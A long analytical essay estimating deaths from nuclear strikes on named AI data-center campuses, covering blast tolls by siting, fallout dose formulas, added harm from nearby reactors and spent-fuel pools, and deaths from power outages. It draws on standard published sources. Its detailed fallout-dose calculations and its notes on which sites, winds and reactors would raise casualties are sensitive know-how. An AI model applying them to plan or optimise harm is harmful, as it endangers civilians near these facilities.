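A 1-megaton weapon would kill roughly 45 to 80 times as many residents in Northern Virginia as at Hyperion. If 5,000 workers were on site in both places, it would kill roughly 13 to 22 times as many people in total.

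OpenAI has chosen an even more sparsely populated place, Shackelford County, Texas, for another of its Stargate campuses. The county had 3,105 residents in 2020, just over one per square km, and more than half live in the county seat, Albany. A 1-megaton air burst would kill about 170 residents if they were spread evenly across the county, some 500 to 900 times fewer than in Northern Virginia. The toll would be several times higher if the campus were close to Albany. A crew of 5,000 would again account for most of the deaths.

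So the basic claim behind remote siting is correct for blast and fire. The trouble is that few of the largest campuses are truly isolated. Of the five with the greatest planned capacity, four have a city of at least 75,000 people wholly or partly within about 20 km:

- Fairwater Wisconsin is in Mount Pleasant, close to both Racine and Kenosha.
- New Carlisle is just west of South Bend.
- The New Mexico campus is in Doña Ana County, which averages only 22 people per square km, but it is at the southern end of the county, beside the urban area of El Paso and Ciudad Juárez.
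- Colossus 2 is on the edge of Memphis.

Hyperion is the exception, because the nearest city, Monroe, is about 50 km away. Among the campuses already operating, the one in Abilene has the whole city within 20 km. In China, Gui'an borders the suburbs of Guiyang. Horinger is more than 20 km from the center of Hohhot, but some of the city's southern suburbs may be within that distance.

A city 20 km away is outside the 2-psi circle of even a 1-megaton air burst, so most people in South Bend would not be among the immediate deaths counted here. Flying glass from broken windows would injure many people there. The 20-km test is useful because it identifies places where the death toll depends on things the builder does not control, such as a larger weapon, a warhead that misses, or new suburbs.

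The choice of weapon can also affect the death toll more than the campus's location does. A 15-kiloton weapon would kill 2,700 to 9,100 residents in Northern Virginia, about the same as or fewer than the 5,000 to 15,000 a 1-megaton weapon would kill at New Carlisle.

### When people move in

Loudoun County had about 170,000 residents in 2000 and 421,000 in 2020. If the population had grown evenly across the county, the same weapon on the same spot would have killed about two and a half times as many people in 2020 as in 2000. But most of the new residents settled in the east, near the data centers, so the increase there was probably larger.

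Data centers and houses have been built closer together. The Central Pines planners say homes and data centers in Loudoun are now next door to each other, and note a growing practice of buying offices and tearing them down to build data centers. On November 17, 2026, the county's supervisors voted 7 to 1 to stop approving data centers and substations for up to 12 months, according to Baxtel, a trade directory. Such a pause limits new data centers near existing houses, but it doesn't stop developers from building new houses near existing data centers.

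The death toll at an isolated campus would be even more sensitive to population growth nearby, because so few people live there now. If a town of 10,000 people grew up within 4 km of Hyperion, deaths from a 1-megaton air burst would rise from 1,800 to nearly 12,000. A 15-kiloton weapon might kill nobody in a town more than 3 km away, and a company could reasonably hope to keep houses that far from its buildings.

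Protecting people from the larger weapon would take much more land. A circle with a 7 km radius covers 154 square km, or about 38,000 acres, 38 times the reported size of the Abilene campus. To keep that area empty for decades, a company would have to buy it, or a local government would have to ban building there and give up the growth that is often its reason for accepting a campus.

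## How far downwind would fallout kill?

All estimates so far of deaths from strikes on AI campuses assume an air burst, which leaves little local fallout. By a rough calculation, a 1-megaton ground burst could give a fatal dose to people sheltering in ordinary houses about 65 km downwind, and a 100-kiloton ground burst could do so at about 23 km. Smaller doses, which cause cancer years later, could reach cities hundreds of kilometers away.

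### How fallout forms and travels

A ground burst produces heavy local fallout because the weapon's radioactive vapor condenses with soil into particles heavy enough to fall quickly. About 60 percent of the radioactivity from an explosion on land comes down as early fallout, according to the chapter *Residual Nuclear Radiation and Fallout* in the standard American handbook, Glasstone and Dolan's *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1977).

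An air burst still produces some fallout. If the yield is below about 100 kilotons, most of the debris stays below about 9 km, where rain can wash it out over the following weeks. This fallout can contaminate milk thousands of kilometers away, but the doses are far too small to cause radiation sickness.

The cloud from a ground burst rises far above the surface winds. *Radioactive Fallout and Potential Fatalities from Nuclear Attacks* (Philippe and Stepanov, 2023) calculates that a 300-kiloton ground burst produces a cloud 14 km tall, with about 80 percent of its radioactivity above 8 km. The jet stream blows eastward at that height, and over northern China it can reach 40 to 60 meters per second (roughly 90 to 130 miles an hour).

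The falling particles pass through layers of air that may move in different directions. If the layers all move the same way, the fallout lands in a long, narrow plume. If the wind direction changes with height, the plume is shorter and wider, and the dose along its middle is lower. Faster winds carry the fallout farther and reduce the dose close to the explosion.

Rain and hills can concentrate fallout in hot spots. After an American test called Boltzmann, surveyors found a patch about 60 miles (100 km) beyond the Nevada Test Site that was seven times as radioactive as the land around it. The patch was just downwind of a mountain range, and there were reports of rain nearby.

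### The seven-ten rule

As a rule of thumb, the radiation from fallout weakens by a factor of ten each time its age increases sevenfold. The rule approximates this formula, with time in hours:

dose rate = (dose rate at 1 hour) × time^(−1.2)

The dose people receive falls more slowly than the dose rate, because each tenfold drop in the rate takes seven times as long as the one before. If the rate is 1,000 rads an hour one hour after the explosion, someone outdoors would receive about 1,600 rads between hours 1 and 7, another 1,100 by hour 49, and 740 more by the end of two weeks. Leaving shelter after two days would therefore still be dangerous in the worst areas.

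People farther downwind receive a smaller dose, partly because the fallout has had more time to decay before it arrives. The handbook gives the example of a 2-megaton ground burst, with half of its energy from fission, in a 15-mile-an-hour wind. Twenty miles (32 km) downwind, a person outdoors would receive more than 1,000 rads in the first 6 hours and about 2,000 rads in the first 18. At 100 miles (160 km), the fallout would not begin to arrive until after 6 hours, and the total dose by 18 hours would be about 80 rads.

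### The missile silos, with modern weather data

*Under the Nuclear Cloud*, a website that Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security made with the Brown Institute for Media Innovation, applies current methods to the attack that American officials argued about in the 1970s. It assumes one 800-kiloton ground burst on each of the 450 US missile silos. The researchers simulated the attack 365 times, using the recorded weather for each day of 2021. They tracked the fallout particles for 48 hours with HYSPLIT, a US government program that models how material moves through the air, and added up the outdoor dose over four days.

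On average, 1 to 2 million people would die, even if everyone could shelter with food and water for several days. Most people in Montana, North Dakota, Nebraska, and even South Dakota and Minnesota, which have none of the silos, live where the average outdoor dose would exceed 1 gray (100 rads), enough to kill some vulnerable people.

This is the strongest evidence that fallout from a strike on a remote target can kill people far away. But it describes 450 ground bursts totaling 360 megatons, and much of the danger comes from overlapping plumes. The average of 2,200 to 4,400 deaths per warhead is close to what the Princeton group found for silos in 1986, and either average would be misleading if applied to a single explosion.

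The website does not give the number of deaths for each day, but Philippe and Stepanov report the spread for a similar attack on China, again using every day of 2021. They assumed two 300-kiloton ground bursts on each of 270 new silos in three fields. With shelter, an average of 4.6 million people in China would die, with a standard deviation of 2.1 million and a toll of 13.9 million on the worst day. Without shelter, the average would be 18 million.

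Deaths varied much more from day to day in places where the wind seldom carried fallout. North Korea would have about 7,300 deaths on average but 427,000 on its worst day. An average can make such a place look nearly safe, even though an attack on a day when the wind blew toward it would be a disaster.

Strikes on the silo field near Ordos in Inner Mongolia, roughly 700 km west of Beijing, would cause about 70 percent of the deaths. With a bad wind, the attack could kill about half of Beijing's 21 million people, even if they were warned to take shelter. Outdoor doses in major cities, including Beijing, could exceed 2,000 rads over two weeks. The attack would put two warheads on each of the field's 82 silos, or 164 in total. A dose of 2,000 rads therefore averages about 12 rads per warhead, which is too little to make anyone visibly ill.

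### One ground burst

The handbook's idealized dose contours make it possible to estimate the deaths from a single ground burst. For a given yield and a 15-mile-an-hour wind, they give the length and width of the area where the dose rate one hour after the explosion would exceed a chosen value. For 1,000 rads an hour, with the yield in kilotons and the distances in miles:

length = 1.8 × yield^0.45

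width = 0.036 × yield^0.76

For 1 megaton (1,000 kilotons), the area is 40 miles long and 6.9 miles wide, or about 65 by 11 km. The formula assumes all the yield comes from fission and the ground is perfectly smooth. If half the yield comes from fission, the dose rate is half as high, and the handbook recommends multiplying by a further 0.7 for fairly level countryside. With both corrections, the dose rate at the line marked 1,000 rads an hour is 350 rads an hour.

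A person outdoors on that line would receive roughly 900 to 1,100 rads in two weeks, according to the decay formula. If the LD50 (the dose that kills half of those who receive it) is 350 rads, about half the people there with a protection factor of 3 would die. The handbook's 3,000-rad line, corrected in the same way, corresponds to about 3,300 to 4,000 rads outdoors, which would kill about half the people with a protection factor of 10.

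Each area in the table is calculated as an ellipse. Deaths equal the area's population, assuming that as many people survive inside the line as die outside it. The last three columns give deaths from fallout alone, by population density in people per square km.

| Yield and protection factor | Length and width | Area | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megaton, factor of 3 | 65 by 11 km | 560 square km | 5,600 | 56,000 | 560,000 |
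| 1 megaton, factor of 10 | 34 by 4.7 km | 125 square km | 1,250 | 12,500 | 125,000 |
| 100 kilotons, factor of 3 | 23 by 1.9 km | 35 square km | 350 | 3,500 | 35,000 |
| 100 kilotons, factor of 10 | 12 by 0.6 km | 6 square km | 60 | 600 | 6,000 |

These rough calculations leave out the body's repair of radiation damage, which would save some people, and any dose received after the first two weeks, which would kill others. They also assume that people go indoors. For someone who stayed outside, the lethal distance from a 1-megaton burst would be about 115 km.

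The total death toll also includes deaths from blast. At OTA's death rates for the ground burst in Detroit, the blast from a 1-megaton ground burst would kill as many people as live on about 47 square km, compared with 128 for an air burst. If half the population has a protection factor of 3 and half a factor of 10, blast and fallout from the ground burst would together kill as many people as live on about 390 square km, three times as many as the air burst would kill. At 100 kilotons the two would kill about the same number. The difference grows with yield because a tenfold increase in yield multiplies the area of lethal fallout by about 16 or 20, but the area of a given blast pressure by less than 5.

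Wind direction can matter more than average population density because people are not spread evenly. Monroe, about 50 km from Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, had about 48,000 residents in 2020. A 1-megaton air burst at the campus would do little harm there. If a ground burst sent the middle of its plume over Monroe, the outdoor dose would be around 1,500 rads. Nearly everyone with a protection factor of 3 would die and nearly everyone with a factor of 10 would live, so up to about 24,000 people could die. Monroe is west of the campus, though, and high-altitude winds usually blow toward the east.

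The National Research Council found the same sensitivity to wind with a more detailed model. One of its hypothetical targets was 13 km from a small town and 60 km from the nearest city. A 300-kiloton weapon exploding just below the surface there would kill from 15,000 to 800,000 people, depending only on the wind direction. In half the cases, the toll was between 20,000 and 90,000. For a target inside a city of 3 million, total deaths varied by less than a factor of two, because the blast would kill so many people whatever the wind direction. The expected toll was much lower for the remote target than for the city, but the toll of any particular attack was much harder to predict.

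The council assumed that everyone was outdoors, which makes those death tolls high. Keeping everyone indoors reduced average casualties at its remote targets by a factor of 2 to 8. At the target near the small town, a 10-kiloton weapon with the worst wind killed about as many people as a 250-kiloton weapon with a favorable one. The council expected rain, which its calculation left out, to make the results vary even more.

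### Castle Bravo

On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test known as Castle Bravo. It was the largest American nuclear test, at about 15 megatons, and far more powerful than its designers had expected, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). The bomb was only 7 feet above a coral reef, so the fireball drew up a lot of pulverized coral.

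Bikini was remote, and the task force in charge had weather balloons and forecasters and could postpone the test. *The Bravo Accident* attributes the fallout on inhabited islands to an unexpected shift in the wind. But it also reports that by midnight before the test, forecasters had seen that light and variable winds at low altitude raised the chance of fallout in the wrong place. The task force downgraded the outlook to unfavorable, moved its ships 50 miles farther out to sea, and went ahead with the test.

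Fallout from the Bravo test exposed 239 Marshallese on three atolls, 28 American servicemen on a fourth, and 23 Japanese fishermen aboard the *Lucky Dragon*. In *Castle Bravo*, a history published by a US defense agency, Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) count about 665 overexposed island residents and call Bravo the only American nuclear test that caused prompt harm to civilian populations.

The contamination extended more than 330 miles (530 km) downwind. Glasstone and Dolan estimate that in a belt about 170 miles long and up to 35 miles wide, most of it ocean, the fallout would have threatened the lives of nearly everyone who stayed four days without protection.

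At the uninhabited northwestern tip of Rongelap Atoll, 100 miles from the explosion, the four-day dose was 3,300 rads. The islanders were about 25 miles farther south, where the four-day dose was 220 rads. They received up to 175 rads before ships evacuated them about 44 hours after the fallout began. If the plume had passed slightly farther south, it would probably have killed most of them.

Bravo was 15 times as powerful as the largest weapon considered here for an AI campus, so its fallout distances can't be used to estimate those from a strike on one. The forecasting failure is more relevant, because an attacker in wartime would probably know less about the winds over enemy territory than the task force knew about the winds over its own test site, and might be unwilling to wait for better weather.

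### Downwind of West Texas and Inner Mongolia

There seems to be no published fallout study for a strike on the AI campuses in West Texas. The usual eastward winds would carry fallout from the Abilene area across ranchland and small towns toward Fort Worth, about 240 km away, and Dallas beyond it. More than 7 million people live in their metropolitan area.

Based on the handbook's contours, a 1-megaton ground burst would expose people outdoors in Fort Worth to about 90 rads over two weeks with a 15-mile-an-hour wind. A 45-mile-an-hour wind would raise that to about 250 rads, because the fallout would travel farther and arrive sooner. The dose in an ordinary house would be about 30 to 80 rads. Few people who stayed indoors would die of radiation sickness, but some of those who stayed outside might.

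The early deaths would occur much closer to the campus. If the wind blew toward open ranchland, there might be only a few hundred to a few thousand such deaths. But if the plume from the Abilene campus crossed the city beside it, doses near the middle of the plume could kill people even in basements. Most of this danger is absent at the campus in thinly populated Shackelford County, though a plume could still cross the county seat.

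In Inner Mongolia, Horinger is roughly 400 km from Beijing, and Jining, the main urban district of Ulanqab, is roughly 300 km away. Both are much closer to Beijing than the Ordos missile field is, and the prevailing high-altitude winds blow in the city's general direction. By the same method, a 1-megaton ground burst near Jining could give people in Beijing 60 to 170 rads outdoors, or about 20 to 55 rads in a building with a protection factor of 3. Many of Beijing's apartment buildings would protect people better than that.

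So one ground burst on an AI campus would do less harm to Beijing than an attack on the Ordos silos could. Several ground bursts might come closer, because their doses would add up wherever the plumes overlapped. A different wind would put other cities at risk. In the silo study, wind blowing toward the southeast carried dangerous fallout over Taiyuan and Zhengzhou, and sometimes as far as Shanghai.

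### Cancers in later years

Cancer can follow a dose far too small to cause radiation sickness, usually years later. Researchers generally estimate the number of cancers by assuming that the risk is proportional to the dose, however small the dose is:

cancer deaths = people exposed × average dose × risk per rad

Daugherty and colleagues took figures from a 1980 National Academy of Sciences report that together imply 170 to 500 deaths per million person-rads (the number of people multiplied by their average dose in rads). The National Research Council uses a 5 percent risk of death per sievert (100 rems), which equals the top of that range.

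Suppose a plume from West Texas or Inner Mongolia gave a million city dwellers an average of 20 rads. The total would be 20 million person-rads, which implies 3,400 to 10,000 eventual cancer deaths. If the plume covered 3 million people at the same average dose, the estimated deaths would triple. These estimates assume that cancer risk is proportional to dose, which scientists still dispute at very low doses.

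Hardly any of these deaths would be recognizable as the result of the attack. About a fifth of people, or 200,000 out of a million, die of cancer anyway. An increase of 2 to 5 percent, spread over decades, might show up only in careful statistical analysis.

Cancers make up a larger share of the deaths at a remote target. Including them doubled the death toll for the council's target near a small town but added less than 20 percent for its urban target, probably because more of the people exposed to fallout from a remote target live far enough away to survive the first weeks. Casualty estimates that stop at 30 days, as many of the Cold War ones did, could therefore make remote siting look safer than it is.

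The Marshall Islands show how long the medical consequences of fallout can last. Between 1993 and 1997, Takahashi, Schoemaker and colleagues examined 3,709 Marshallese born before Bravo, about 60 percent of those still alive, and diagnosed 30 thyroid cancers (*The Relationship of Thyroid Cancer with Radiation Exposure from Nuclear Weapon Testing*, 2007). Some of these cancers would have occurred without the tests, so the count alone does not show how many the fallout caused.

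### Milk, crops and water

The thyroid is vulnerable because it collects iodine, including iodine-131, a radioactive form, half of which decays every 8 days. Fallout lands on grass, and a grazing cow can eat the iodine from about 50 square meters of pasture in a day. The cow passes up to 1 percent of it into each liter of milk. About 30 percent of the iodine a person drinks in the milk collects in the thyroid, which weighs only about 2 grams in an infant. The National Research Council estimates that fallout that gives people an external dose of 1 rad could give an infant's thyroid 16 rads through milk.

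This makes fallout on farmland more harmful than its small population suggests. Goats are a particular concern because they pass about ten times as much of their daily iodine into each liter of milk as cows do. The council also lists sheep, horses and camels as milk animals outside the United States, which is relevant to Inner Mongolia. Mengniu, one of China's largest dairy companies, is based in Horinger.

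Most of this harm is preventable. Farmers can feed their animals stored hay, dairies can throw away contaminated milk, and doctors can give people ordinary iodine so that the thyroid takes up less of the radioactive kind. These measures depend on quick warnings, radiation monitors and other supplies of food. A family with one cow might hear the warning too late or have nothing else to give its children.

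Damage to crops depends on the season. OTA expected fallout in January to do little direct harm to agriculture. In spring it could kill young plants, and just before the harvest it could make the fields too dangerous to enter. Leafy vegetables are a bigger problem than grain because they catch the most fallout and people eat them soon after picking. Grain is usually a smaller problem unless farmers harvest it right after the fallout lands.

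Some land would be unusable for longer. OTA thought that the outer part of the plume from a 1-megaton ground burst would take two or three years to become safe by peacetime standards, and the inner part about ten. By the handbook's contours, people outdoors would receive at least roughly 200 rads in two weeks across an area of about 2,500 square km. In West Texas or Inner Mongolia, that area could include many ranches or herding villages whose people survived the attack but could not go home.

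Drinking water is probably less dangerous than food. Rivers and large reservoirs dilute the particles, and the council reports that water was not a significant source of exposure downwind of the Nevada tests. Even after the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident contaminated rivers that feed the Kyiv Reservoir, drinking water accounted for little of the dose.

Small, shallow lakes with little outflow are more vulnerable. After Chernobyl, fish in some Swedish and Norwegian lakes accumulated cesium-137, which loses half its radioactivity every 30 years. The council doubts that a nuclear explosion would have the same effect, because an explosion creates much less long-lived radioactive material than a reactor accumulates over several years.

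## What would a damaged nuclear reactor add?

Some technology companies buy electricity from nuclear plants, and at least one AI campus is beside a plant. If a nuclear weapon destroyed a reactor as well as the campus, the reactor would add fairly little to the radiation people received in the first two days. It would add much more over the following weeks, and it could make an area the size of New Jersey uninhabitable for years.

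### Which campuses are near reactors?

Amazon's campus in northeastern Pennsylvania is next to the Susquehanna nuclear plant, whose two reactors can produce 2.5 gigawatts. Talen Energy developed the campus and sold it to Amazon in 2024. Talen's *Powering Data* lists AI and cloud computing as the campus's uses. The campus was designed for 960 megawatts and had a direct connection to the plant, according to World Nuclear News' *New supply agreement expands Talen-Amazon partnership*. Later in 2024, federal regulators rejected a proposal to send more power over that connection.

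The companies agreed on a different arrangement in June 2025. Power Magazine reported that the plant would supply 300 megawatts directly until a refueling outage in spring 2026, then send its output to the grid, with a local utility delivering Amazon's share. The contract covers up to 1,920 megawatts, some of which may go to other Amazon sites in the state. The change does not move the campus any farther from the reactors.

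Luzerne County, where the plant is, had about 141 people per square km in the 2020 census, and Columbia County, just west of the plant, had about 52. The same rough method used for the other campuses gives 16,000 to 44,000 people within 10 km and 65,000 to 180,000 within 20 km. Berwick, the nearest sizable town, has about 10,000 residents and is about 8 km away. Blast and fire from a 1-megaton air burst would kill roughly 6,400 to 18,000 residents, slightly more than at New Carlisle.

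Microsoft, by contrast, has an agreement with the Crane Clean Energy Center, the surviving reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, where the other reactor partly melted down in 1979. Crane closed in 2019, and its owner, Constellation, is preparing to restart it. World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026) gives 2027 as the expected restart date and says that federal regulators have let Constellation transfer 760 megawatts of grid connection rights to the plant. In September the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found that the restart would have no significant environmental impact, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026).

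Crane will supply the grid, and Microsoft's data centers will draw power from it elsewhere, so a strike on one of them would not damage the reactor. An attacker who also wanted to cut off the electricity might strike the plant itself, which is about 16 km from Harrisburg, Pennsylvania's capital. Some writers on deterrence count energy infrastructure as a target.

More contracts of this kind may soon follow. Crane is one of three closed American plants that their owners are trying to restart, and two of the three have contracts with large technology companies, according to ABC News' *US reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing demand, power data centers* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* names Microsoft and Google as backers.

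China's commercial nuclear plants are on or near the coast, hundreds of kilometers from the inland data-center clusters at Horinger, Gui'an and Ulanqab. A strike on one of those clusters would therefore be unlikely to damage a power reactor. Data centers near the coast could be much closer to a reactor.

### Why a reactor's radiation lasts longer

Weapons and reactors both split heavy atoms, and the fragments are radioactive. A weapon creates all its fragments at once, so most of the early radiation comes from atoms that decay within hours or days. In a reactor that has run for years, short-lived atoms decay about as fast as new ones form, while long-lived ones accumulate. The most important of these are cesium-137 and strontium-90, which each lose half their radioactivity in about 30 years.

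Ewing (2022) calculates in *Nuclear reactors in a war zone* that a 20-kiloton weapon releases as much energy as a 1,000-megawatt reactor produces in a day. That comparison counts only the reactor's electricity. The reactor produces about three times as much heat, so by a rough calculation it would produce as much fission product material as the weapon in about eight hours.

Reactor operators also store spent fuel, which stays hot and highly radioactive after they remove it from the core. They keep it under water in pools for at least several years, and a pool can contain more cesium than the reactor beside it.

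The table gives cesium-137 in petabecquerels (PBq), each equal to a million billion atomic decays per second. The weapon figure is a rough calculation based on about 6 PBq per megaton of fission. The figures for Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian nuclear plant, are derived from assumptions in *Could an attack on Ukrainian nuclear facilities cause a disaster* (Kang and Lisowski, 2022). The other figures come from *Reducing the Danger from Fires in Spent Fuel Pools* (von Hippel and Schoeppner).

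| Source | Cesium-137 (PBq) |
|---|---|
| 1-megaton weapon, half of its energy from fission | 3 |
| Released in the Fukushima accident, 2011 | 6–20 |
| Released in the Chernobyl accident, 1986 | 85 |
| In the core of one Zaporizhzhia reactor | 310 |
| In that reactor's spent-fuel pool | 790 |
| In an average American spent-fuel pool | 2,400 |

The core contains about 100 times as much cesium-137 as the weapon would create, and the average American spent fuel pool contains about 800 times as much. These figures don't show how much would escape.

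### The first days and weeks

*Radioactive Fallout* (Shapiro, Harvey and Peterson, 1986) has the fullest comparison of a weapon's fallout with a reactor's. It considers a 1-megaton ground burst on a large reactor, with all the weapon's energy coming from fission. In the worst case, the explosion would turn the whole core into dust and carry it up with the weapon's debris. Even then, the weapon would account for most of the gamma-ray dose in the first 48 hours. The core's radiation would match the weapon's after about 5 days. After two months, ten years' worth of spent fuel would also give off more gamma radiation than the weapon's debris.

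A simple formula extends this to other weapons. The weapon's dose rate falls as time^(−1.2), and a core's falls roughly as time^(−0.2), so the ratio between them grows in proportion to time:

core's dose rate ÷ weapon's dose rate ≈ days since the explosion ÷ (5 × megatons of fission)

The formula is reasonable for the first few weeks. If half the energy of a 1-megaton weapon came from fission, the core would overtake it after two and a half days. For a 100-kiloton weapon with the same fission share, this would take six hours. Shapiro and colleagues also expected the core to matter more at lower yields.

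By a rough sum of these dose rates, a fully dispersed core would raise people's dose by 15 to 25 percent over the first two days and by 60 to 90 percent over two weeks. These figures apply near the edge of the area where fallout from the 1-megaton weapon would kill half of those in ordinary houses. If nobody left, the two-week increase would roughly double the area of lethal fallout. People who left after two or three days would avoid most of the extra dose.

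But the worst case may be close to impossible. Shapiro and colleagues call it "debatable" whether a weapon could disperse a core in this way, and note that other researchers thought some of their assumptions highly improbable. Several heavy barriers surround a core, and the explosion would have to break up the fuel inside them and lift it into the cloud. If the core melted instead, some of its more volatile material could escape, but it would contaminate a much smaller area. OTA expected that fallout from a destroyed reactor would not be much more intense or widespread than a weapon's ordinary fallout on the first day. It thought the main difference would be that survivors might have to shelter for months if nobody evacuated or decontaminated the area.

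Without a nuclear explosion to disperse the core, the danger is smaller still. In *Catastrophic Releases of Radioactivity* (Scientific American, 1981), the physicists Steve Fetter and Kosta Tsipis concluded that the worst conceivable reactor accident would be far less destructive than a nuclear weapon, even if the weapon did harm only through radiation. Later accidents fit that conclusion. According to von Hippel and Schoeppner, no member of the public died promptly of a high radiation dose at Chernobyl or Fukushima. Researchers have projected tens of thousands of eventual cancer deaths from Chernobyl and perhaps a thousand from Fukushima.

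### Land lost for years

After Chernobyl, the authorities made people leave places with more than about 1.5 million becquerels of cesium-137 per square meter. If all 3 PBq of cesium-137 from a 1-megaton weapon landed evenly, it could contaminate 2,000 square km to that level. The real area would be much smaller. Other fission products would make more of the land dangerous at first, but most of them would decay within a few years.

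A spent-fuel fire could contaminate far more land. If a pool loses its cooling for long enough, the water boils away and the metal tubes around the fuel can catch fire. The NRC studied a hypothetical fire of this kind at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, about 60 km from Crane and 150 km from Susquehanna. It estimated that a release of 330 PBq would displace an average of 4.1 million people from 24,000 square km and eventually cause 20,000 cancer deaths.

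Von Hippel and Schoeppner think the NRC's methods understate the danger. They modeled a release of 1,600 PBq from Peach Bottom, the NRC's average for a fire in a densely packed American spent-fuel pool, using actual weather from the first day of each month of 2015. Their results imply that about 15 million people would have to move at the Chernobyl threshold. Much of the difference between this figure and the NRC's later national estimates came from different assumptions. The NRC apparently allowed for shielding from buildings, although federal relocation guidance excludes it. Peach Bottom also has more people around it than most American plants.

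The weather matters as much here as it does for a weapon's fallout. Von Hippel and Schoeppner calculated the effects of a fire in Fukushima's reactor 4 spent-fuel pool, which held about 900 PBq of cesium. With the winds of April 9, 2011, most of the cesium would have blown out to sea, and 1.6 million people would have had to leave. With the winds of March 19, which they treat as a near-worst case, 35 million people would have had to leave, including people in Tokyo.

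Kang and Lisowski simulated an attack that disabled the cooling systems at one Zaporizhzhia reactor. They assumed that half the cesium in the core and three-quarters of the cesium in the spent-fuel pool escaped. People in up to five countries might have had to move, depending on the weather and on whether the core, the pool or both released cesium. The simulation used weather from only two weeks in March 2021, so it can't tell us much about how likely each outcome is.

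All these estimates are for fires or meltdowns, which release cesium fairly near the ground over a day or more. A nuclear explosion would carry it much higher. For a 0.9-megaton ground burst, Shapiro and colleagues assumed that half the radioactivity would come down as local fallout and nearly all the rest would enter the stratosphere. Half the cesium in an average American pool would be about 1,200 PBq, several times the release that the NRC expected to displace 4.1 million people. If a weapon dispersed the fuel in a pool, the relocation estimates would therefore be a fair guide to the scale of the problem, but not to which places would be contaminated.

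Strontium-90 is mainly a danger in food. Shapiro and colleagues estimate that one reactor and its spent fuel could contain more of it than a 1,000-megaton attack would create. They cite a calculation that an attack on the whole American nuclear industry would leave about 60 percent of the country's grain-growing capacity in areas contaminated above the permitted level. An attack on one plant would affect a small fraction of that land, but it could still put many farmers out of business if the plant were upwind of good farmland.

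Plant owners can reduce this danger in peacetime by moving older fuel out of pools and into dry storage. The NRC found that doing this at a Peach Bottom pool would cut the cesium released in an accident there to about 1 percent of what it would otherwise be. A release of that size would displace about 120,000 people for a year or so. The NRC decided not to require the change because it considered a fire too unlikely, but its analysis did not include terrorism or nuclear strikes.

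### If the reactor lost its cooling

A strike on a campus several kilometers from a reactor might leave the containment building intact but cut off the plant's outside power. Operators would shut the reactor down, but its fuel would keep producing heat. By a rough calculation, a 1,000-megawatt reactor gives off about 200 megawatts of heat just after shutdown, 15 megawatts a day later and 1 or 2 megawatts after ten months. Pumps have to remove that heat, and if the grid is down, emergency generators have to power the pumps.

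At Fukushima, a tsunami knocked out nearly all the cooling and emergency systems at four reactors within an hour of the earthquake. In the three that had fuel in their cores, the water boiled away and the hot fuel reacted with steam to produce hydrogen. The first reactor building exploded about a day after the tsunami, and another two days later. The containments and buildings still held in about 98 percent of the cesium from the three melted cores, so a strike that only cut off cooling would probably contaminate much less land than one that dispersed the core.

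The operators had more time with the pool at reactor 4. Its fuel would have heated the water almost to boiling in about three days, and the level would then have fallen by about 0.7 meters a day. Without added water, a fire would have started roughly two weeks after the earthquake. Workers pumped in less water than they thought, but additional water happened to leak in from the space above the reactor, next to the pool.

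Two weeks might be enough time after an air burst, because there would be little local fallout and crews from elsewhere could reach the plant. A ground burst on a neighboring campus could make the plant too radioactive for anyone to work outdoors for days. Many of the plant's own staff might be dead or injured. The work at Fukushima was difficult even without these two problems.

With working emergency equipment, the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant has withstood shelling and repeated power loss without a large release of radiation. Russian forces shelled the site in March 2022 and then occupied it. The plant has lost all outside power several times since, and it ran on emergency generators for about a month from September 2025. All six reactors were in cold shutdown by April 2024, well before that outage, which Scientists for Global Responsibility say reduced the risk somewhat.

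The American Nuclear Society was more confident. In a statement quoted by Common Dreams, it said that after ten months of shutdown the reactors no longer produced enough heat for a prompt release of radioactive material, and that it could not foresee harm to the public even from bombardment or sabotage. However, it was not considering a nuclear explosion, which could spread radioactive material without the fuel's own heat.

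A government that expected an attack could shut down reactors near its AI campuses. Shutting them down even a day ahead would greatly reduce the heat that operators had to remove, but it would barely reduce the amount of cesium. Shutting down Susquehanna would also take 2.5 gigawatts off the grid before any attack.

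## How many people would die for lack of electricity, water and services?

In past outages, roughly 100 people died for every million who went a week without power, though the true rate could be anywhere from a third of that to twice as high. At 100 deaths per million per week, a month-long blackout in a city of a million people would kill about 400, and the city could be hundreds of kilometers from the explosion. By comparison, the blast from a 100-kiloton air burst over the Hyperion campus in Louisiana would kill slightly fewer than 400 nearby residents.

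### How an outage kills

The winter storm of February 2021 in Texas shows how people die when the power fails. Insurance Journal (2022) gives the state's final breakdown of 246 deaths:

| Cause | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Cold | 161 |
| Existing illness made worse, for example by lost dialysis or oxygen | 25 |
| Dangerous roads | 22 |
| Carbon monoxide | 19 |
| Fire | 10 |
| Falls and other injuries | 9 |

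Electric heating stops in an outage, and so do most gas furnaces, because their fans and controls need electricity. In a heat wave, people lose air conditioning instead. Some people run generators or burn fuel indoors, which causes many of the fires and carbon monoxide poisonings during outages. Home oxygen machines and ventilators stop when their batteries run out.

Hospitals have emergency generators, which need regular deliveries of diesel. Care homes are often less well prepared. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* compared 231 Texas homes that reported losing power or water with the rest of the state's nursing homes. Losing either was associated with a death rate about 0.13 percentage points higher. The difference appeared in the third to fifth weeks, so a count that stopped after a few days would have missed it.

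Water supplies usually fail after the power goes out, because utilities need electricity to treat and pump water and to move sewage away from homes. If the pumps stop for long, sewage can get into rivers and wells, and people without power may be unable to boil their drinking water. Shops lose refrigeration and card payments, and filling stations can't pump fuel.

These failures would also make fallout more dangerous, because people might have to leave their shelters to find water or escape the cold.

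### Does the campus share its power?

Some AI campuses have gas turbines that supply only the campus. Destroying those turbines would not cut off anyone else's electricity, although the same explosion might bring down nearby power lines.

Other campuses buy power from plants that also supply homes. The Susquehanna nuclear plant served the regional grid for decades before Amazon bought the campus next door. The gas plants that the utility Entergy is building for Hyperion will also feed Entergy's grid, which supplies much of Louisiana.

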